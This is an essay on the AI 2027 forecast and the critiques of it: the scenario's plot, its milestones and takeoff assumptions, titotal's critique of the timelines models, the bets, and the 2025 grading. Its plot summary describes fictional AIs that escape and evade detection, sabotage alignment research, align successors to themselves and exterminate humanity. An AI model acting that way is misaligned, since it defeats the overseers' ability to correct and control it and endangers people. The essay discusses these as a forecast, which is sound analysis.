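# "AI 2027: Responses": Zvi Mowshowitz's roundup of critiques of the AI 2027 scenario

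## AI 2027 and Mowshowitz's two posts about it

AI 2027 is a forecast in the form of a story. It follows AI month by month from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, when AI overtakes people at every intellectual task. It then continues in less detail to about 2030, by which time humanity has either died out or narrowly kept control. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it on 3 April 2025 as the first major release of the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts AI development. Five days later Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running blog on AI, gathered the reactions in a post, *AI 2027: Responses*, and answered many of them.

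Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who wrote an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. *Introducing AI 2027* (Alexander, 2025), which announced the sequel, opens with what the earlier forecast got right and wrong. Lifland described how the team divided the work in an interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026). He wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, and Larsen joined about six months later. Dean covered computing power and security, and Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The team wrote one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded the result and started over. It also drew on about 25 rounds of a wargame and comments from more than 100 people.

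Several technical supplements accompany the story, which mostly does not dramatise their results. Lifland told Filan that he and his co-authors finished the supplements on timing fairly late, when moving the story's dates by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting, so those supplements mainly explain the authors' reasoning. A flaw in one of the models therefore weakens the case for the dates but does not show that the flaw produced them.

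AI 2027 invited debate, offering $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good rival scenario.

### The story

The leading company in the story is OpenBrain, a fictional American firm that stands in for the real ones. Its competitors are three to nine months behind. In mid-2025 companies start selling personal assistants that are AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, but they bungle many of the tasks. Coding agents do better. OpenBrain focuses on AI that can speed up AI research, and by early 2026 its model Agent-1 is helping the company improve its algorithms 50% faster. Later that year China, which has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, starts to merge its best researchers into a single effort around a company called DeepCent. In America the job market for junior programmers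 is in turmoil.

Up to this point, AI 2027 extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. It warns that its forecasts become much more uncertain from 2027, because AI is by then accelerating AI research.

In January 2027 OpenBrain is training Agent-2 continuously, updating it every day. Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress. OpenBrain's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection, so the company decides not to release it. In February Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and the race with China tightens.

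AI takes over coding in March and the rest of research during the summer. By June most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute usefully. The US government gives the company a role similar to a defence contractor's. The AIs have become misaligned, meaning they pursue goals other than those their developers tried to give them. Staff notice signs that the AIs are sabotaging research on misalignment, and someone quits and leaks a memo to *The New York Times*. A committee of officials and company leaders then has to vote on whether to slow down, with China only a few months behind.

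The scenario branches here. In the race ending, the committee decides to continue. By now the AIs are designing their own successors, which they align to themselves. They spread through the company and the government, and in 2028 they direct explosive industrial growth in which robots build more robots. The United States and China then agree on new chips that will run only an AI that serves both sides' goals. Both countries' AIs are misaligned, so the deal binds only the humans. By 2030 the AIs can survive without people, and they kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon.

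In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain gives up a few months and switches to a safer way of building its models. The new AIs turn out to be aligned, although their developers never had time to make sure. A similar deal with China follows, this time with an aligned American AI and a misaligned Chinese one. Humans keep control, but Alexander expected power to fall by default to a few dozen technology magnates and members of the executive branch, and thought "technofeudalism" was a fair description.

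The authors consider the race ending more likely, and they wrote it first. Lifland told Filan that they tried for some time to write a hopeful branch in which the world pauses long enough to solve a hard alignment problem, but could not make the geopolitics believable. The branch they published works only if two or three months are enough. Mowshowitz likewise wrote, in his one-sentence summary of the plot, that survival depends on a key choice and on "us essentially getting lucky in various ways".

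### Milestones, takeoff and the progress multiplier

Much of the argument over AI 2027 is about the year 2027 itself, and it uses terms from one of the scenario's supplements. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) uses four milestones to mark AI's progress from good programmer to superintelligence.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work in AI research, 30 times faster than the company's best coder, with 30 copies for every human researcher on 5% of the company's computing budget | March 2027 |
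| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human AI researcher, with the same advantages in speed and numbers | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research at a level as far above the best human as twice the distance from the company's median researcher to its best | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, at a level above the best professional by twice that person's lead over the median one | December 2027 |

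The gap between the first two rows matters most for the later disputes. A superhuman coder writes and runs experiments, but the definition does not require it to be good at choosing them. People with good "research taste", the ability to tell which experiments are worth running, still direct the work. A superhuman AI researcher needs no such direction. In its later forecasts, the AI Futures Project used a plainer test for the first step. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "automated coder" as an AI that a company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers.

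Takeoff is the period from the superhuman coder to superintelligence, which lasts nine months in the scenario. Kokotajlo and Lifland envision a takeoff driven mainly by software. Developers can use a better algorithm in the next training run almost at once, while a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in quantity, so AI can improve AI faster through software than through hardware.

The progress multiplier measures how much AI speeds up a company's progress on its algorithms. With a multiplier of 1.5, the company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier already includes the time spent waiting for experiments to finish. It doesn't cover increases in computing power, which account for about half of AI progress. AI 2027's estimates rise from 5 for the superhuman coder to 2,000 for superintelligence.

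Such numbers sound less strange given that the multiplier only compares two speeds, and progress can still reach a limit. If human researchers working alone halve the cost of training a given kind of model every year, a multiplier of 100 means the cost halves every 3.65 days. But if the humans would have hit diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, the AI hits the same limits and stops making progress after 18 to 37 days.

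### The most likely year and the median year

The title misled many people. The year 2027 was the authors' mode, the single year they thought AI of this kind was most likely to arrive. When they published, all their stated medians, the years by which they thought it was as likely as not to have arrived, were later than 2027.

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives median forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches top experts across the board. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. For the superhuman coder alone, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) reported medians of 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic, while a panel of professional forecasters said 2033. The ranges were wide, with Lifland's 80% interval running from 2026 to beyond 2050. Alexander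 suggested reading the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about a fifth of possible futures would move at least as fast.

Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, explained in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* why the most likely year can be so much earlier than the median. Surprises can speed up AI, but a firm regulation or a collapse of civilisation could delay it by more. This gives the distribution a long tail on the late side, which makes the median later.

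The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* makes the same point with arithmetic. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening, a writer who picks the most likely outcome at every step leaves out all three. Yet if they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the odds are roughly two to one that at least one happens. A story without such shocks will probably move faster than the real world. Lifland conceded to Filan that the team probably should have included more wild events, though each would have given critics an easy target.

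A critic who argues only that AGI will probably arrive after 2027 therefore doesn't disagree with the authors, while one who thinks 2027 is absurd or whose median estimate is 2060 does.

The authors are partly to blame for the confusion. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the project began. It moved to 2028 shortly before publication, and the team kept the old date partly because, in Alexander's words, "it would be annoying to change". A note in the scenario calls AI's leap during 2027 "roughly our median guess", and Mowshowitz introduced the scenario to his readers as an attempt at "a baseline or median scenario". When several newspapers later reported that the authors had pushed back their forecast, they compared the old mode with a new median and so overstated the change. The AI Futures Project corrected them but granted that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently. It had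 already added a note on the point to the scenario's front page in November 2025.

The medians moved later through 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group judged that events were running at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

### Mowshowitz's stake in the project

Mowshowitz read the AI 2027 website before publication and offered what he called minor notes. AI Futures Project's *About Us* thanks him among dozens of other reviewers, including sceptics such as Gary Marcus. He had also recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which backs work on humanity's long-term prospects. He had ranked the project first among all the charities in that round, and said he would do so again.

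Mowshowitz had also played the AI 2027 wargame, which takes 8 to 14 people about four hours. It starts in April 2027 of the story, just after an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen model weights. Players act as the decision-makers from that point. In his session, the players ended up doing whatever the superintelligent AIs advised, which he took as a sign that people could lose control gradually without any AI having to seize it.

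Mowshowitz disclosed the review, the wargame and the grant recommendation at the start of his first post on the scenario, but they still make him a sympathetic reviewer. His praise for the project's worth is the part to discount most, since he had already recommended it for a grant. His answers to particular objections can be judged on their arguments. The scenario's authors trusted him enough to name him as a possible judge of a bet on how accurate it will look in April 2028.

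### How the two posts divide the work

The companion post came out on 7 April 2025, the day before the roundup. It covers a three-hour podcast in which Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Kokotajlo and Alexander. The entries are ordered by timestamp, and each reports what a speaker said, with Mowshowitz's opinion in a note beneath. Patel was sceptical about a fast takeoff and pressed the point for much of the conversation, so Mowshowitz makes his fullest arguments about bottlenecks, robots and whether many AIs could coordinate in this post.

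The 8 April roundup covers everyone else. It starts with the press, under a heading for Kevin Roose's article in *The New York Times*, and includes reactions from individual critics. One of them, Wei Dai, a regular on the forum LessWrong, commented that Mowshowitz had misspelled his name. Readers also quoted back passages about how anyone will agree on the scenario's accuracy afterwards, whether an AI that had to do all its reasoning in plain text would waste computing power, and whether intelligence alone can produce military breakthroughs. Mowshowitz calls the forecast "Scenario 2027" throughout both posts. He told readers to skip whatever did not interest them, especially the long quotations.

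AI 2027 is long and has several technical supplements, and some of the most detailed criticism took more than five days to appear. The AI Futures Project published its own collection of replies a few weeks later, which lists Harms's objections and briefly answers a few. It discusses Steve Newman's argument that a single bottleneck would disrupt the takeoff at greater length, mostly by quoting a long rebuttal from Ryan Greenblatt that the authors endorse.

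Mowshowitz did not fully summarize the plot and urged people to read the original. He also wrote that "for bandwidth reasons" he would not lay out all his disagreements with the scenario, though he might do so in a third post. So when he defends the authors against a critic, he is saying only that the particular objection fails. He may well disagree with parts of the story he doesn't discuss.

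## Whether a detailed scenario helps, and how to judge its accuracy

Critics of AI 2027 often failed to separate the questions of whether the forecast had good evidence behind it, whether publishing it did any good, and how to judge its accuracy later. These questions can have different answers because a well-supported forecast can do harm if its readers act badly on it, and a scenario can be useful even if it gets every date wrong.

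### The evidence behind the story

Kevin Roose's *New York Times* column, the first reaction in the roundup, also ran in a Malaysian newspaper as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (The Star, 2025). Roose visited the authors' office and liked the exercise more than the forecast. He agreed that powerful AI was coming soon, but he wasn't convinced that an AI with superhuman coding skills would automatically pick up everything else it needs to reach general intelligence. He was also wary of predictions in which progress is smooth and free of major bottlenecks.

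Ali Farhadi, who runs the Allen Institute for AI, a research lab in Seattle, was harsher. He reviewed the report and told Roose that it didn't "seem to be grounded in scientific evidence" or in how AI was really developing. Roose quotes no specific error from him, so the criticism is hard to test. The supplements do contain evidence, so Farhadi is wrong if he meant that the authors had none. His criticism is stronger if he meant that the evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion, because the measured trends support the scenario only to the end of 2026. Nobody had data on what happens once AI does most AI research, and for 2027 the authors relied on models filled in with their own estimates.

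They could also point to Kokotajlo's record. In *AI 2027: Dwarkesh's Podcast with Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander*, Mowshowitz called Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast "remarkably accurate given the difficulty level of such predictions". Alexander listed some misses in *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to first beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a wave of AI-generated propaganda that did not arrive.

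The success of Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast is a good reason to take AI 2027 seriously up to about the end of 2026, but a much weaker reason to believe the rest. One success is a small sample, and people hear about a forecaster partly because the forecast came true. The 2021 forecast was also mostly about what human researchers would build over the next five years, while the second half of AI 2027 is about what AIs will build. Kokotajlo has written that AI 2027 feels more speculative to him than the earlier forecast did when he wrote it, because its subject is inherently harder to predict.

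### Whether a forecast can bring about what it predicts

Saffron Huang, who works on the societal impacts of AI, objected to the aim of predicting AI accurately. She called it "highly counterproductive for good outcomes" in a post shortly after the scenario's release, and developed the argument in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, an interview with Jessica Dai published by Reboot.

Her argument starts from the fact that forecasters are part of the world they forecast. The people who read AI forecasts also fund, build and regulate AI, whereas, as Dai noted, nobody's guess about the next pope changes who becomes pope. Huang compared it to venture capital, where hype about a product attracts money that then makes the product win. When forecasters with strong credentials publish one smooth story with specific dates, readers with no firm views may take it as the default and either give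 up or prepare for the race it describes. A friend of hers in AI safety found the scenario depressing.

She also complained that the authors drew attention to a single line on a graph and mentioned their wide margins of error only after they had anchored the reader to that line. She found little in the story for an ordinary reader to do. Even the committee's vote struck her as bleak, since the fate of humanity depends on whether it splits 6–4 or 4–6.

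Kokotajlo and colleagues state in the scenario's introduction that it "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they aim for predictive accuracy. In a footnote, they add that they are "emphatically" not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hope the events never happen. This answers a charge of bad faith, but Huang's argument doesn't depend on one, because a forecast can influence people in ways its authors don't intend. The authors also wanted some influence, since they write in the same introduction that they hope to start a broad conversation about how to steer toward good futures.

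Kokotajlo gave Huang a fuller reply, which she summarised for Reboot. He didn't expect the scenario to have that much influence. He said a positive vision and policy recommendations would follow, and would make more sense to people who first understood where things were heading by default. He also thought there were "no adults in the room", so a public debate was better than quiet appeals to a few powerful people. Huang thought he underrated his influence and asked why the team hadn't waited and published everything together.

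She was right about the scenario's influence. Kokotajlo and colleagues counted almost a million visitors to the website within weeks. In May 2025 Ross Douthat, another *New York Times* columnist, interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast and told him that the report had given him about two hours of dark thoughts before his job and children distracted him. The same month Douthat interviewed US Vice President JD Vance, who said he had read the paper.

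Douthat asked Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. The blogger SE Gyges, whose critique appeared on LessWrong as *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, took this as evidence that the scenario had failed. If the scenario was meant to make officials take a pause seriously, it had reached one who saw a pause mainly as a way to lose to China. A LessWrong commenter disagreed, arguing that American policymakers had treated new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade, so getting a vice president not to dismiss a pause outright was a remarkable result for one piece of writing.

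One remark isn't enough to settle this. Vance's worry about China also drives the scenario's race ending, so the story may have strengthened it, but he could easily have had that worry without reading AI 2027.

The bigger problem with Huang's argument is that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all already predicted AGI within about five years, and they had the money to act on it. If a prophecy was fulfilling itself, it was mostly theirs. AI 2027 added a detailed account of how AGI might go wrong, and leaving it out would have left the companies' more optimistic version in place. This doesn't answer her complaint about timing. AI 2027 could have marked the points where a different law or company decision would have changed the outcome, as she and Dai suggested, without making the forecast less accurate.

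### The use of a story that will probably be wrong

Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true. If a scenario contains 20 independent claims and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.8²⁰, or a little over 1%. Lifland accepted this trade-off when he spoke to Filan. The team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and he thought a specific hypothesis was worth working through even if it was unlikely.

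Writing a detailed scenario also helps its writers notice what they have overlooked. While drafting a later scenario, the AI Futures Project wanted to have the United States and China agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. The team then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify compliance, and that much of this technology didn't exist. It added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop the technology, and changed its own policy priorities to match.

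The story helps readers if it provokes them to say what they expect instead. Alexander hoped people would think "no, that's totally wrong, and write their own thing". The blogger Taylor Lunt quoted that line in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, called the scenario "way off" and made rival predictions. The authors did their arithmetic about shocks in reply to another such timeline, by a writer called Yitzi, in which all three shocks happen and delay the takeoff until the next decade.

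Mowshowitz called AI 2027 "a serious attempt to write down what the future holds". His posts show that, despite his disagreements, the scenario was useful to him because it gave him specific assumptions to examine. One concerned the computing cost of reasoning only in plain text, which he called "perhaps the key question in the whole scenario". A vague warning about superintelligence would not have raised that question. Harms, who expected a messier and somewhat slower course of events, wrote for MIRI that he was very glad the scenario existed and was telling lots of people to read it.

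The usefulness of detail doesn't explain why the authors chose a faster story than their own medians implied. *Comments on AI 2027*, a LessWrong critique, grants that confident, precise forecasts attract attention and that concrete details make them easier to falsify, but its writer saw no reason to tell "a confident, high precision story that you don't even believe in". One of the scenario's authors replied that the scenario contained caveats in several places and asked what had made it seem confident, but conceded that the team perhaps should have stretched the story out. Roose also noted that a writer who wants to hold people's attention may leave out boring outcomes, such as one in which AI mostly behaves well and causes little trouble, and neither published ending resembles that.

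### Bets on the outcome

Mowshowitz expected people to disagree about the scenario's accuracy whatever happened, "so long as it isn't completely off base". But one of his readers predicted that if the story was anywhere near right, there wouldn't be much left to argue about by 2028. The reader has a point about extreme outcomes, since a superintelligence would be hard to miss. Mowshowitz's view fits intermediate outcomes better. If AI automated coding in 2029 and everything else then followed in the order AI 2027 describes, its authors could reasonably say that they had understood the process, and a critic could reasonably say that they were two years out on a three-year forecast.

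A bet forces both sides to agree in advance on how to judge a scenario's accuracy. Kokotajlo and colleagues announced two bets in the weeks after publication. In one, Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, bet that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast as of April 2028. If Kulveit is right, the authors pay him $100. If the new scenario is as accurate as the old one, he pays them $800. The judges will be chosen from a list of Mowshowitz, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, Daniel Eth and the three best AIs available at the time.

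If *p* is the chance that the new scenario matches the old one, the authors' expected gain in dollars is 800*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is 1/9, or about 11%. The bet makes sense for Kokotajlo only if he thinks the chance is higher, and for Kulveit only if he thinks it is lower. Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, sided with Kulveit, calling the odds "criminal" and saying that the team was basically giving its money away. He apparently thought the new scenario had less than a one-in-nine chance of matching the old one. That is a milder criticism than it sounds, because the 2021 forecast set a very high standard on an easier subject.

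Diego Basch's bet is simpler. He wins $100 if AI has not reached the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028, and otherwise the authors win $100. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the software company Vercel, will judge. Lifland's median for this milestone was 2030 when AI 2027 came out, so by his own forecast his side of this even bet was more likely to lose. An outsider may also find it hard to check the milestone's figures for speed and number of copies.

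Most of the bets people offered the authors came down to whether AI would rapidly improve itself in 2027 or 2028. Most of the story's later events depend on that, so they will tend to come true or fail together, and counting them separately would exaggerate the evidence they provide. The authors therefore asked for conditional bets on what would happen if AI did rapidly improve itself.

### The authors' grading of 2025

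The predictions for 2025 were the first to come due, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded them in February 2026 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025, and in the scenario the leading AI company's value reached $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October, after about six months, so the pace on that measure was roughly a third.

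Other results were closer, as some of their figures show. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix real software faults. The time horizon is the length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
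| Time horizon, against the curve as first published | Pace of 1 | Pace of 0.66 |
| Time horizon, against a corrected curve | Pace of 1 | Pace of 1.04 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace and judged most of the non-numerical predictions to be on schedule. For example, companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants and the agents struggled to find regular users, as predicted. In July 2026 they added a preliminary estimate of about 75%, based on newer data.

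Dai had predicted to Huang that if some event failed to happen on time, the forecasters would say that the general trend still held rather than admit they were wrong. They did better than that, publishing a list of their predictions with the results and an unflattering headline figure. Still, they graded their own predictions, and the result depends on the method they chose. They averaged within categories of prediction before combining the results, which gave figures between 58% and 66%. Using the individual predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, and the forecasters explained why they trusted these figures less.

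The time horizon rows show a similar problem. The graph the authors first published contained an error, so the same data put AI either well behind the forecast or slightly ahead of it, depending on which curve counts as the prediction. How much AI speeds up AI research matters most to the story, but it is even harder to grade because nobody measures it directly. The authors found it behind schedule mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how large the speed-up was in early 2025.

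The takeoff in AI 2027 runs from January to December 2027, which is 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would start after about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65) and end after about 49, so it would run from about December 2027 to May 2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to October 2028. These dates assume a constant pace. In February the authors expected the pace to drop because computing power and research staff would grow more slowly, and their adjusted range was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

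AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred, but most other forecasters predicted slower progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress, as did Todd's own forecasts from March 2025, which many readers had dismissed as hype. Those who were too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies, and only slightly so. Compared with these errors, AI 2027's looks fairly ordinary. However, the comparison covers only the years in which people still do most of the research.

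## How soon AI could automate coding, and how fast progress would then go

The forecast that AI could go from writing code to superintelligence during 2027 depends on four claims:

1. A superhuman coder could arrive by early 2027.
2. Such an AI would make AI research several times faster.
3. The gains would compound, so that superintelligence follows within about a year.
4. A superintelligence would soon change the physical world.

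Modest doubts about each of the four claims are enough to produce Alexander's estimate of a 20% chance of progress this fast. If each claim has a two-thirds chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is about 20%.

A fast takeoff is also more likely if the superhuman coder arrives early. As Lifland explained to Filan, nobody knows how much each increase in computing power and research will improve AI's capabilities. If AI automates coding within a year or two, it will have needed relatively little of either, and the remaining steps will probably need relatively little too.

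### The curve behind the 2027 date

Lifland and Jurkovic built their simpler timelines model on data from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR had found exponential growth in AI's time horizon, which is the length of coding tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025, at an 80% success rate, and estimated when it would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic set the required horizon at a month and a half, and Lifland set it at ten years.

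AI 2027 splits most of its probability about equally between two curves. In one, the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. In the other, called superexponential, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last. On that curve, *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

A rough calculation shows that the choice of curve matters a great deal. The calculation assumes a 2,000-hour working year and leaves out any help AI gives to research.

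| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's, which adds more than two years on the constant curve but only about eight months on the superexponential one.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist titotal (2025), examines the code and objects most to this curve, which reaches infinity on the same date whatever the starting horizon. When a Reddit user started the model at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026.

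The AI Futures Project gave its full answer in December 2025, in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. It argued that the doubling time is tied to a level of capability, so anyone who starts the model with a much weaker AI should also start it with a much longer doubling time. That is a good answer to the nanosecond test, but it doesn't remove the underlying worry about how much depends on the 10%. The time to infinity is the first doubling time divided by that figure, so 5% would give 90 months and 15% would give 30. Lifland and Jurkovic had used exactly 10% in every run, without explaining why. Lifland later treated the figure as uncertain.

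METR's 11 data points are too few to show which curve is right. titotal fitted two curves to them about equally well, and one predicts an infinite horizon by 2030 while the other predicts a few months. Six such models give dates for the superhuman coder ranging from mid-2026 to never. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have suited the project's own blog.

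The case for the superexponential curve is mostly conceptual. Lifland told Filan that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks should be easier than going from one minute to five. In his view, short tasks require many separate pieces of knowledge, while very long ones mostly require planning and noticing mistakes, skills that carry over from task to task. He also expects AI to eventually beat people at tasks of every length, which would make its time horizon infinite.

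titotal doubted that long tasks get easier in this way. An amateur can do a week's work by following tutorials and copying code, but a year-long project takes someone with years of experience, and AI has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. Mowshowitz sided with Lifland. He thought a person who can reliably keep up an effort for a year has solved most of what makes ten years hard, and that the rest is largely ageing and changing priorities, which AI doesn't face.

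Lifland's argument is convincing about the far future, but it doesn't show that growth becomes superexponential in time for 2027. If he is right, AI's success rate should start to fall less steeply as tasks get longer, and he told Filan in 2026 that this was perhaps not happening yet. He had still raised the weight he gives to superexponential growth from 45% to about 90%.

### The error in the model and Mowshowitz's verdict

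The critique also found an error in how the model handled AI's help with research. When run backwards, the model implied that AI progress was already 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup from AI was 3–30%.

The cause was a bug in how the code interpolated the speed-up from AI. Lifland put the speed-up at about 1.1 in 2025 and 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. He meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives a speed-up of 1.87 at the halfway point. The code interpolated the whole number and gave 3.06, so the simulation greatly overstated how much AI would help before the superhuman coder arrived.

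Fixing the bug pushed the median date of the superhuman coder back by nine months. The AI Futures Project paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. After all the corrections, Lifland's median in this model moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred a second, more complicated model. They described fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, to predict when AI would match the best human score. But titotal found that the simulation did not use this prediction and instead ran on estimates the forecasters had typed in themselves. Lifland said the fit had informed those estimates and agreed that the write-up should have made this clear.

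Mowshowitz answered the critique in a separate post, *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He thanked titotal for the substance and accepted a good deal of it. He agreed that the model needed more uncertainty nearly everywhere, that the authors should be more sceptical about how much AI helps before it can fully automate coding, and that the last part of the second model was mostly guesswork. He objected to the word "bad" in the title and to what he saw as a demand for the accuracy of physics. In his view, the criticisms challenged only the dates and probabilities and left the basic story intact. He found 2027 "a totally plausible time" for a superhuman coder, though his own median was substantially later.

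titotal and Mowshowitz disagreed most about what to do with a weak model. titotal objected most to people "basing life decisions" on one and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Mowshowitz replied that people have to decide anyway. Lifland's example was law school, which costs a lot up front and pays off over a whole career. Someone who enrols without thinking about AI is in effect betting that AGI is far away. That is true, but a person can take the possibility of AGI arriving soon seriously without trusting a model's 55% over its corrected 30%.

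The economist Tyler Cowen took the affair as proof that such work needs traditional peer review. Mowshowitz thought that absurd, because a critic had found the mistakes and the authors were fixing them: "This is the peer! This is the review!" But this review came only after the forecast had reached a very large audience, and a referee who read the code might have raised the same points before publication. One of the forecasters commented under Mowshowitz's post that the timelines model had received perhaps 5% as much effort as the scenario, that almost none of the scenario's reviewers seemed to have looked at it, and that nobody had raised titotal's points before publication.

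### Whether faster coding means faster research

In the podcast that Mowshowitz's companion post covers, Patel asked how quickly AI would have advanced if companies had had superhuman coders in 2017. Kokotajlo guessed that progress on algorithms would have been five times as fast, but overall progress only 2.5 times as fast, because the supply of computing power would not have grown any faster. He guessed that a superhuman AI researcher would make progress on algorithms 25 times as fast.

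If algorithms account for a share *a* of normal AI progress and computing power for the rest, overall progress is 5*a* + (1 − *a*) times as fast as normal. Setting this equal to 2.5, to match Kokotajlo's first two figures, gives *a* = 0.375. With the same share, a superhuman researcher would make overall progress 10 times as fast. This is only an illustration, because Kokotajlo didn't state a share and the calculation assumes that gains from the two sources add up.

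Patel mainly objected that research on algorithms itself needs computing power. He also argued that companies keep their core research teams small, which suggests that more people would not help much. He said that one Napoleon may be worth 40,000 soldiers, but ten Napoleons aren't worth 400,000. Kokotajlo replied that he and his co-authors had already allowed for steeply diminishing returns to extra minds, and that the gains came from thinking faster, working in parallel and having better research taste. Mowshowitz found this convincing and called broad scepticism about it "a rather bizarre position to take". He argued that a company's best people would obviously get more done with many fast, capable agents at their command.

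Faster AI would certainly speed up research, but the dispute is over how much. Suppose an AI does everything in research 30 times as fast except wait for experiments. For research as a whole to go five times as fast, waiting can take up no more than about 17% of the original time. For it to go 25 times as fast, waiting can take up less than 1%. Speed alone might therefore make research five times as fast, but almost certainly not 25 times. Reaching 25 times depends on taste, because a researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them. Patel's objection is therefore much stronger against the superhuman researcher's 25-fold multiplier than against the coder's fivefold one.

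A LessWrong commenter who had reviewed a draft of AI 2027 began to disagree with the scenario at June 2027, when OpenBrain's human staff become mostly redundant. The commenter expected people to still be better than AI at tasks that take a week or longer. They also expected AI to improve slowly at these tasks, because real-world feedback takes time and experiments on week-long tasks use a lot of computing power. Lifland holds almost the opposite view, that long tasks get easier to master. If the commenter is right, AI could automate most coding and still leave people in charge of research for years.

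### How the gains could compound

Faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research further. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose each generation of AI doubles the speed of research. If each generation also takes 1.5 times as much research to produce as the last, it arrives in 75% of the time. If the first generation takes six months, all later ones combined take another 18 months. But if each generation takes three times as much research, it takes 50% longer to arrive than the last, and progress slows even though research is faster.

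Nobody has measured which case applies. Lifland told Filan that the authors were very uncertain, and that a very fast loop looked quite plausible under their estimated values. titotal was confident that a software-only takeoff would not work, but gave no argument for this in the critique. In his comments for MIRI, Harms put the most likely date for humanity losing control at 2028 instead of late 2027, and called the difference a nitpick.

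Patel asked whether there was any precedent for scaling up one input enormously while the others stayed the same. Kokotajlo suggested the industrial revolution, when economic growth stopped depending on population growth. Mowshowitz thought the parallel made sense, since machines let each worker produce more and AI could do the same for thinking. The comparison supports faster growth, but the industrial revolution took generations, so it offers little evidence about whether a takeoff could happen in a single year.

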